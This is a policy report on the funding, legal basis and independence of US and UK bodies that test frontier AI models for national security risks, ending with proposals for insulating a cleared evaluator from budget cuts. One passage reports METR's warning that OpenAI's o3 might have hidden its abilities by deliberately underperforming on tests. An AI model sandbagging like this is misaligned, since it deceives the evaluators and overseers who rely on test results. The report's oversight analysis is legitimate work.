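The government does much of its AI testing for national security through its own bodies, which can clear their own staff and do not need a sponsor. The best known is a small center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

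The center tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan.

Other agencies contribute expertise through joint groups. NIST set up one called TRAINS in November 2024, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a new multi-agency task force that will test models for national security risks. Such groups do not appear to have budgets of their own that could be cut, but an agency can weaken a group by assigning its specialists to other work.

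The center's own budget is small, and published figures for it vary. In a letter asking for full funding, U.S. House members (2026) wrote that Congress had provided $1.85 billion for NIST in fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI work, of which $10 million was for the center. NIST (2026) listed the center's current funding as $11.0 million in a budget presentation. The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and considers that far too little. The $15 million may include money from elsewhere in the government.

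The statement that accompanied the spending law called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but "up to" $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give the center much less than $10 million and still follow the statement. Even the $55 million minimum may not be enforceable, because GAO treated amounts in a similar statement as having no legal force when it ruled on the Homeland Security layoffs.

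For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House proposed almost the same total for the laboratories. Congress had not settled the amounts in early December, and the stopgap law expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws generally keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level, so the center cannot count on the increase yet.

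No law specifically requires the center to exist. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until such a bill passes, the Commerce secretary can reorganise or close the center without asking Congress to repeal a law.

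### A larger request and fewer reports

The center lost two directors in 2026, though nobody cut its appropriation. In April the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The director of NIST has since run the center on an acting basis. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce secretary to explain both departures. He first wrote that Fall had resigned, then cited reports that the White House had ousted him.

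In June the administration told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while it carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Commerce Department also deleted the web page about the May testing agreements without giving a reason. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautions that the deletion did not necessarily mean the programme had ended.

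The pause was incomplete. In July NIST published a preliminary assessment, made with the UK's AI Security Institute, of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking abilities. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of models' risks in chemistry, through a partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Khanna's narrower complaint was that the center had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had directed it to study them and publish "as appropriate".

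Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. But this is a much stronger reason to withhold technical details than to withhold the general verdict, and it hardly applies to propaganda. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the administration's security aims but still asked it to let the center publish as much as possible. In the letter released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that other researchers build on the center's findings, and that its public work had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

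By October the White House was planning to move three senior officials out of the center to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The official reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. Six months earlier, the Commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

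In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not name its two main sources, because they feared repercussions for current staff. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result.

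The center's mission has also shifted. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus: spreading AI use through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. An office with those aims can still test American models for dangers, but it also has a reason to want them to do well.

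The administration asked for more than twice as much money for the center while restricting what it could publish and taking over some of its management, so a guaranteed appropriation would not have prevented these changes. It would still help, because an evaluator should not have to depend on lobbying by a company whose models it tests. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the AP.

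### Classified testing under the National Security Agency

The order that prompted the June pause, Executive Order 14409, moved the most sensitive decisions to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It calls for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and NIST is only consulted.

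Developers may then give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement.

The order provides no money, because a president cannot appropriate any. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that agencies must use existing appropriations and the order leaves unclear what resources they will have for the technical work. The NSA's budget is classified, so the public would probably never learn that the testing had lost its funding.

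The NSA process also rests on an executive order, so a future president could end it on their first day in office. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which contained some similar tasks, on his first day back in office.

Outsiders know little about how the process works. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the national cyber director's office later declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

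The NSA has expertise in cyber operations, and hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies could design a better classified test. But *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that the agency's judgment needs a check, because its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The article proposes that research centers with long-term government agreements assess the models, while federal agencies keep the final decision.

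### The Pentagon and its research centers

The Pentagon's AI office buys and distributes the technology that needs testing. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed it from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes its job as getting AI tools to troops "at speed and scale". The office supports the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse battlefield data. Existing programmes continue under the new name, which some experts find more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

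The defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to form a team, led by this office, to assess AI models. Little public information is available about the team's staff or funding. Its statutory basis is firmer than the NIST center's, but the 2025 cuts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office showed that a statute gives a body little protection when the secretary controls its staffing. The office also has to deliver AI quickly, which makes it poorly suited to house people who might recommend a delay.

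The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are in a stronger position. Private operators run them under long contracts with NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, which pays for the work from its own appropriation. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear weapons risks in 2024. The laboratories will always need classified access because they design and maintain warheads, so they would keep their clearances if an AI project ended. NNSA could still stop the AI testing by assigning the specialists other work, and outsiders might not notice.

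The laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and so are most of the centers that the Federation of American Scientists suggests as assessors. It suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure rooms, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI companies.

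This argument works well for commercial models, but less well for systems the sponsor built or bought. An agreement can last five years, but the sponsor still controls the individual orders under it, as the Institute for Defense Analyses found in 2025.

### Private evaluators and the British institute

METR and Apollo Research test advanced models without any known access to classified information. Neither Congress nor OMB can stop donations to METR, but both evaluators depend on AI companies for access to models.

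The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. This is an exaggeration, because the NIST center and its British counterpart also test models. But both test American models by agreement with the companies, so the companies have some control over those tests too.

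Commercial firms also do this work. Scale, which published the chemistry test with the NIST center, has sold data and services to AI developers for years, and Meta took a 49 percent stake in it in 2025. The test may well be good, but Scale would still be an odd choice to judge models from Meta or its competitors.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the obvious foreign comparison. The AP estimates that the American center's $10 million is about an eighth of the institute's annual budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute establishes it. Its money comes from the department's budget, which the Treasury plans several years ahead and Parliament approves annually. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit.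 British ministers could close it about as easily as the Commerce secretary could close the American center, but it is much larger, and its closure would be harder to overlook.

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. Where it gives no amount, no reliable public figure exists for AI testing alone.

| Evaluator | Money and term | Legal basis | Classified access | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
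| NIST center (CAISSI) | Up to $10 million from NIST's appropriation for fiscal 2026; now on stopgap funding | None of its own; a House bill would provide one | Possible for cleared federal staff | Commerce secretary, NIST's director, OMB or Congress |
| Interagency testing groups | Apparently staff time that each member agency pays for | Agency decisions | Through the member agencies | Any agency can withdraw its people |
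| NSA testing process | Existing classified appropriations | Executive order of June 2026 | Full | The president, or the NSA's director by moving staff |
| Pentagon AI office and model assessment team | Annual defence appropriations | Department order for the office; fiscal 2026 defence law for the team | Yes | Defence secretary; only Congress can repeal the team's mandate |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | NNSA's annual appropriation, through long operating contracts | Contracts with NNSA | Permanent, because of their weapons work | NNSA |
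| Other defence FFRDCs | Orders from sponsors, under agreements of up to five years | Sponsoring agreements | Yes, while a sponsor needs them | The sponsoring agency |
| METR | Donations | Private organisation | None known | Donors; AI companies can refuse access |
| Apollo Research | Private funding | Private organisation | None known | Funders and customers; AI companies can refuse access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million a year from its department | None of its own | Possible for cleared government staff | British ministers |

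Every evaluator in the table with secure classified access belongs to the government or depends on an agency for most of its work. The private evaluators are freer to criticise a government programme but have no known access to its secrets.

### Pressure on a supplier

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic also involved a government contract, but Anthropic was a supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. By May 2026 the administration had removed Anthropic from a Pentagon AI contract over what The Next Web calls alleged safety-related constraints, meaning limits on how the military could use its models.

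A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms is normally free to buy from someone else. Anthropic lost business and influence over how the military uses AI, and other suppliers may have concluded that setting such limits would bring them similar losses. But Anthropic was not checking the Pentagon's systems for Congress or the public. When an agency drops an evaluator, decision-makers lose an independent source of information about whether a system works, and they may need it most when the agency does not want to hear the findings.

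The dispute may nevertheless have affected an evaluator. Burns, who ran the NIST center for four days that April, had worked at Anthropic. Khanna wrote that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility toward the company, but he offered no direct proof and asked the Commerce secretary for the actual reason. Anthropic kept its testing agreement with the center, and a spokesperson told Axios in May that the partnership was "ongoing".

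## Funding arrangements that would protect a cleared AI evaluator

Congress has several ways to make an oversight body harder to defund. Federal agencies have already tried most of them, but none protects against every kind of cut. A cleared AI evaluator also cannot rely on private money alone, because it needs at least one government customer to keep its clearance.

### Appropriations that are harder to stop

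Congress can make an appropriation available for two years or more, or set no time limit. An evaluator with such funding can keep working when the next budget is late, and a president who asks Congress in September to cancel the money cannot count on it expiring within days. The Constitution sets a time limit only on money to raise and support armies, which is two years, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd.* (2024). But the inspectors general council had money with no time limit in 2025 and still closed because OMB would not release it.

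A legal floor is a minimum budget or staff size guaranteed by law. A staffing floor might have changed GAO's ruling on the Homeland Security oversight offices, since GAO noted that Congress had not set a minimum number of employees. The floor has to be in the law itself. The "no less than" figure for NIST's AI work is not a legal floor, because it appears only in an explanatory statement. A later Congress can also override a floor by passing a spending law with a smaller figure. A legal requirement to use a group does not guarantee its funding either. The Pentagon requested nothing for JASON for fiscal 2021, although the law by then required it to keep using the group.

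Congress could also exempt an evaluator's money from apportionment, so that OMB could not use that process to withhold it. DeLauro's 2025 *Amendment to Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Bill* would have done this for a new inspector general at OMB. It would have given the office $40 million from OMB's own unspent balances, available until 30 September 2027, and exempted the office's money from apportionment under that law and every later one. The amendment did not extend this protection to the inspectors general council. Congress would still have had to appropriate more money for the office after 2027.

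An exemption like this helps only a body with its own account. An evaluator that the Pentagon pays by contract would still depend on OMB releasing the Pentagon's money.

OMB can also reduce a budget before Congress sees it. Since 1921 agencies have had to send their requests to the president first, but from the 1970s Congress let some of them send a copy directly to its committees. The Congressional Research Service's *When an Agency's Budget Request Does Not Match the President's Request* describes how the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, used this right for fiscal 2018. President Trump proposed $250 million for the commission, the same as the year before. The commission, led by an acting chair from the president's party, asked Congress for $281.5 million.

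One of the two serving commissioners thought even the larger sum was too low. She did not formally oppose it, because the commission had only two members and her objection would have stopped it from publishing any request.

When an agency sends its budget request directly to Congress, legislators can see how much the president has cut from it. They do not have to make up the difference, and the president does not have to include the agency's figure in the official budget, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) explains. For a small evaluator funded by a single line in a defence bill, the main benefit would be that someone in Congress notices the cut.

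### Fees from the companies under review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, must by law recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that taxpayers fund. In its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), that came to about $818.8 million of a $971.5 million budget. The commission expected to raise $188.2 million by charging for particular reviews and inspections, and $630.6 million from annual fees. Annual fees are better for independence because a company cannot lower its bill by getting a friendlier inspection.

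Even with the fees, the commission depends on Congress to set its total budget each year, and the 2026 figure became law nearly four months into the fiscal year. Energy Central reports that the commission also went through a hiring freeze and the 2025 government shutdown.

Steady income did not prevent staff losses either. The commission lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 employees during 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The hourly rate it charges companies then rose from $318 to $337, mainly because it had to spread its costs over fewer people. Its staff was smaller even though Congress had raised its budget by $27.4 million.

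The White House also influenced the fees through a May 2025 executive order that called for fixed caps on what the commission charges for certain reviews. The commission adopted the caps in June 2026, arguing that they would make costs predictable and its own work more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which generally supports reforming the fees, doubted that caps would improve efficiency and wanted them left out. A reviewer who reaches the cap before finishing has to find other funding or rush the rest of the review.

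President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, after Hanson had spoken out about the importance of independence, according to ProPublica. *'Not under attack': NRC chair dismisses claims of Trump interference* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the commission's new chair told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was not under attack. The pressure came from the White House, and industry fees offer little protection against that. These events do not show that the companies paying the fees had weakened a safety finding.

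### Money from outside the annual budget

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has stronger protection. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis to police lenders, and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that it needs no annual vote on its budget. Each quarter the bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve must pay that amount, up to an annual cap that rises with inflation. The law also exempts the money from apportionment.

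Lenders argued that this arrangement was unconstitutional, and a federal appeals court agreed. Under a normal appropriation, either chamber can cut off an agency's money by refusing to pass a bill, whereas the bureau keeps drawing funds until Congress passes a new law. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 7–2 in 2024. It held that an appropriation only has to be a law that names a source of public money and its purpose. The first Congress had let the Post Office and the customs service fund themselves from their own revenue without a time limit.

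The bureau's funding was still vulnerable to whoever directed the bureau. In February 2025 Russell Vought, already the director of OMB, became the bureau's acting head. The exemption from apportionment offered little protection once the same person ran both agencies. That October he said on a podcast that he wanted to close the bureau and expected to succeed within two or three months.

In November the Justice Department gave him a legal reason to stop asking for money. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department now interpreted as profits. The Federal Reserve had none, because its interest costs had exceeded its earnings since 2022. The bureau had still drawn money during those years.

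On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant everything the Federal Reserve earned, and that refusing to request money violated her earlier order. Vought faced possible contempt penalties. In January he requested $145 million for the CFPB but recorded his disagreement, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026).

Two more judges reached similar conclusions in 2026. In March Judge Edward Davila ruled for three community groups that had sued. He said the profits theory would leave the bureau without money during economic upheaval, when consumers need it most (Banking Dive). In September a federal court in Oregon held that the refusal had also violated the separation of powers. The bureau's new acting head must request the necessary money, according to *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*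 (Office of the Attorney General of Maryland), although the government could still appeal. The new head was Mark Paoletta, who as OMB's general counsel had argued alongside Vought that presidents may refuse to spend.

The other side has a real legal argument. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that "earnings" means profits, and that letting the bureau draw on a central bank that is losing money creates a serious constitutional problem.

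Congress could still cut the CFPB's funding. In 2025 it lowered the cap by 43 percent, from $785.4 million the year before to $445 million. The funding arrangement did not protect the staff either. It took a court order to stop the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of them, and an appeals court upheld that order in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*).

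The bureau kept its income only because a union, community groups and state governments went to court. A small evaluator would have fewer allies. A law to protect one should therefore fix the amount and date of payment, so that the money arrives without anyone having to ask for it.

### Long agreements and separate customers

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) gets some protection from its sponsoring agreement, which can last up to five years. Federal rules have long required these agreements to provide for an orderly end and include a plan for any reserves, which is more than an ordinary contractor gets when its contract lapses. But the sponsor still controls the orders that fund the center, as the Institute for Defense Analyses found in 2025.

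A cleared AI evaluator could join an existing center instead of starting its own. It would get secure rooms and colleagues working on other classified projects, so it could keep its clearance if one customer left. But it would have to accept the center's sponsor, which might be the agency that bought the AI system under test.

Several customers protect an evaluator better than one, provided each signs its own contract. JASON served many agencies in 2019 but nearly closed because they all ordered work through one Pentagon office. It also helps if the customers have different interests. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm from air pollution, gets money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, so a finding that upsets one sponsor may please the other. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*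 notes that the institute has one committee to oversee research and another to review the results, both independent of the sponsors.

An AI evaluator could try a similar arrangement with one agency that buys AI weapons and another that worries about their effects, perhaps the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency. But both answer to the same president, so they are less independent of each other than a regulator and an industry are.

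### A pool that chooses the evaluator

Several proposals would have AI companies pay into a common fund that selects and pays the evaluators. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors tested a version of this. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate evaluators after a set period, so that none grew too close to one company.

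The scheme would begin with voluntary contributions, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends a law making payment compulsory, as it already is for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American companies. Companies that fail to pay that board face legal action.

The proposal has unusually detailed rules for spending the money. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. An allocation committee whose members serve fixed terms would compare prices only among bids that met the technical and security requirements. A company could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, regardless of the result. It would also keep a protected reserve for repeating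 tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto that work.

These proposals mostly concern commercial AI. For military systems, the Pentagon's own programmes could pay into the pool. A 1 percent charge on $2 billion of AI programmes would raise $20 million. The inspectors general council pools its members' money in a similar way, and a pool inside the Treasury would need an exemption from apportionment to avoid having its money withheld as the council's was. The pool's managers would also become a new single payer, and an evaluator that offended them could lose all its funding at once.

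In July 2026 the White House was considering a new body to test AI models, but it was unclear who would pay for it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan that month and recommended that the industry fund the body. He compared it to Finra, which regulates the brokerage firms that fund it and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

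In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose that companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funding should pay for deciding what counts as safe. The three, including Nguyen, who was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, also want a small cleared group within the intelligence agencies to inform the tests without writing them.

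The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers have their own money at stake when they judge a developer's risks. This might work for commercial products but is harder to apply to weapons, because the government generally covers its own losses and no insurer would have a reason to assess the risks.

### A private endowment

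An endowment is the best protection against OMB and Congress because neither controls the money, but it is expensive. An evaluator that spends 4 percent of its endowment each year needs $500 million to cover annual costs of $20 million.

A cheaper version is a trust that spends its capital. Meta set one up for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content moderation decisions. The trust initially received $130 million for six years, or almost $22 million a year, and Meta cannot take the money back. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and no contract can be terminated without the agreement of trustees, who serve fixed terms. *Key Institutional Considerations* points out that the board still depends entirely on Meta to refill the trust. Financial pressure on the board is therefore low at first and returns as the money runs out, as it would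 under a five-year contract.

### Four shocks

The table tests each arrangement, used alone, against cuts like those of 1995, 2019 and 2025.

| Arrangement | Congress provides no money | 48 days without apportionment | Non-renewal at a few days' notice | Loss of contractor staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year money | Helps until the old money runs out | No help | Helps only with work already ordered | No help |
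| Legal floor | No help, because a later law can override it | Helps only in court | Helps if the law names the evaluator | Helps if the law also covers contractors |
| Exemption from apportionment | No help | Protects the evaluator's own account | No help | No help |
| Direct budget request | Tells Congress what it is cutting | No help | No help | No help |
| Industry fees | No help if Congress must approve the spending | Helps only with an exemption | Protects if the law requires the fees | No help |
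| Money from outside appropriations | Protects until Congress changes the law | Protects if the law excludes OMB | Protects if nobody has to request the money | No help |
| FFRDC agreement | Helps if the sponsor has other money | Helps with orders already funded | Helps, but the sponsor can stop ordering | No help |
| Several sponsors | Protects other sponsors' payments | Protects payments already committed | Protects the other contracts | Helps if another sponsor can lend staff |
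| Central pool | Protects if companies pay it directly | Protects if it is outside the Treasury | Helps if the pool has other work | No help |
| Private endowment | Protects | Protects | Protects salaries but not access | Can pay for replacements |

Most of these arrangements protect the evaluator's income but don't keep it from losing the contractors it relies on. The cheapest remedy is to employ those people directly. The weapons-testing office lost access to its data for about two months because an outside institute managed the data, so an evaluator should at least keep its own copy.

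### A 40-person evaluator

Suppose a cleared evaluator has 40 people and costs $20 million a year, which is realistic. AVERI, a new non-profit that promotes AI auditing, was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. At that rate, 40 people would cost about $18.6 million a year, and a cleared team also needs secure rooms and computers.

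A reasonable mix would be $8 million from the evaluator's own line in an appropriation, $5 million from a Pentagon contract, $4 million from a separate contract with the nuclear weapons agency, and $3 million from foundations. It excludes money from AI companies because the evaluator would be testing their products.

The reserves in the next table would let the evaluator keep all 40 people through one shock at a time, if Congress restores the money after a year and the Pentagon contract takes a year to replace. The reserve for the loss of contractors is based on outside firms doing $4 million of work a year and replacements costing twice as much for 60 days. The last column applies if a single federal source provides the whole $20 million.

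| Shock | Reserve needed with the mix | Reserve needed with one federal source |
|---|---|---|
| Congress provides no money for a year | $8.0 million | $20.0 million |
| OMB withholds the appropriation for 48 days | $1.1 million | $2.6 million |
| The Pentagon does not renew its contract | $5.0 million | $20.0 million |
| The evaluator loses its contractors for 60 days | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |

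With a mix of funding sources, a reserve of $8 million, less than five months of the evaluator's total costs, is enough to cover any one of these shocks. With a single source, the evaluator would need a full year's budget in reserve. Few donors would provide that much, and few legislators would let the evaluator hold it.

Congress and the Pentagon could both stop paying at the same time. The evaluator would then lose $13 million a year, and its reserve would last just over seven months. If a new Pentagon contract took 23 months, as JASON's did, covering the lost Pentagon income alone until then would take $9.6 million. In that case the evaluator should start shrinking early, while it can still choose which skills to keep.

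Surviving a 48-day delay would cost much less than any of this, about $2.2 million even if OMB held up all $17 million a year of federal payments. OMB's closure of the inspectors general council was so damaging because OMB also controlled the council's reserve. An evaluator should therefore keep its reserve in a private account.

If the evaluator saved $1 million a year, building the reserve would take eight years, longer than any of its contracts is likely to last. Federal cost rules also generally stop contractors from billing the government for a reserve against unforeseen events, so the money would have to come from a founding gift or from whatever profit the evaluator's contracts allow. Once the reserve was large, anyone who wanted to cut the appropriation could point to it as proof that the evaluator did not need the money.

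### What a reserve cannot buy

If the Pentagon contract ended, the evaluator could probably keep its clearance through the second contract, but it would lose access to Pentagon systems. If both contracts ended, its 40 staff could be barred from opening their own reports, even if it still had $8 million in the bank. An agency that wanted to guarantee continued access could also sign an unpaid agreement that ends later than the contract. The clearance rules seem to allow this, but the agency could presumably end that agreement too.

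Money does not guarantee access to AI models either. When METR tested OpenAI's o3, it warned that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results, and that the model could have hidden its abilities by deliberately doing badly (Future of Life Institute, 2026). An evaluator may also depend on someone else's computers, so *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* counts an evaluation as independent only if it is free of undue influence from the developer or whoever provides the testing infrastructure.

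Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that a European code of practice asks developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give outside evaluators free access. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that disputes over publishing the findings soon followed.

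Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies commit money and model access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. A simpler option for military AI is for the Pentagon, as the customer, to require a supplier to admit the evaluator as a condition of the purchase. This would be easiest before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale.

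### What would need a new law

The evaluator could put together much of the mix under existing law. Agencies can sign separate contracts, an existing research center can host the team, foundations can give money, and the Pentagon can require evaluator access in its purchase contracts. AI companies can also start a voluntary funding pool at any time.

Only Congress can give the evaluator its own appropriation, make the money available for several years, set a minimum funding level in law or exempt the account from apportionment. Congress would also have to authorise direct budget requests, compulsory fees or an automatic payment from outside the annual budget. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a September 2025 bill that would have required the Energy Department to offer standardised and classified testing of AI systems, but Congress had not enacted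 the bill by early 2026.

If Congress would agree to only one of these changes, a multi-year appropriation exempt from apportionment would probably be the best choice. Legislators could write both provisions in a few lines of a spending bill, as DeLauro's amendment shows, and they would keep their own power to end the funding.

### The case against insulation

The strongest objection to standing funding is that it weakens voters' control over agencies. A newly elected House majority can cut off an agency that depends on ordinary appropriations. To end standing funding, it also needs the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The lenders warned the Supreme Court that if the consumer bureau's funding was lawful, Congress could fund every civilian agency in the same way. The Court held that the Constitution permits the arrangement, but that does not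 make it wise. Vought told a House panel in July 2026 that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged Congress to limit its funding and powers further, as Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers* reports.

This objection is more persuasive when applied to a regulator than to an evaluator. The consumer bureau can write rules and sue companies, while an evaluator only reports its findings, and elected officials decide what to do about them. They might make better decisions with a report they did not want. Still, $20 million a year is public money, and no Congress should commit it forever.

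As a fair compromise, Congress could guarantee the evaluator's funding for five years and then require a new vote. At least two congressional elections would fall within that time, so voters could change their representatives' minds, but no single official could stop a test halfway through by cutting off the money.

The evaluator's leaders should have fixed terms too. The Supreme Court's 2026 Slaughter ruling mostly removed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. But The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) notes that the Court left room for such protection at a body that exercises no executive power. An evaluator that only tests and reports might qualify, while one that could block a weapon almost certainly would not. No court seems to have ruled on this. A private non-profit avoids the problem because its board appoints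 its leaders.

Oversight bodies with protected funding can also become careless. The inspectors general council had reliable funding for years before 2025, yet its Integrity Committee spent more than three years on one investigation. An evaluator with guaranteed funding might test slowly or keep using methods that newer models have made obsolete.

Outside review is the best answer to this. *Key Institutional Considerations* would have a supervisory body check a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew a credible complaint. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and would get no new work after repeated failures. Cleared staff at GAO or a national laboratory could check classified tests. The reviewers should not come from the agency whose system was tested, because that would give the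 agency another way to punish the evaluator.

An evaluator funded by industry fees may come to serve the industry. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Compulsory fees and assigned evaluators would prevent this, but not slower forms of influence. At Finra, public members must outnumber industry members on the board, yet Nguyen and colleagues report continuing concern that the public members' conflicts of interest can shift the board's priorities.

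Evaluators may also own shares in the companies they test, or hope to work there. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold. Barring lead auditors from joining the company for a year or two after the audit would help, but it would make recruiting harder, because AI companies can pay the same people far more.

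Publishing the evaluator's methods helps against both carelessness and capture, because outsiders can judge the quality of a test without seeing the secret results. Nguyen and colleagues suggest an unclassified rating for everyone, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for those with clearance. The evaluator could also register its test plan with a congressional committee before starting, so that it could not drop the most awkward test unnoticed. Some test questions would still have to stay secret, as the Pentagon's AI testing manual already requires for part of the test data.
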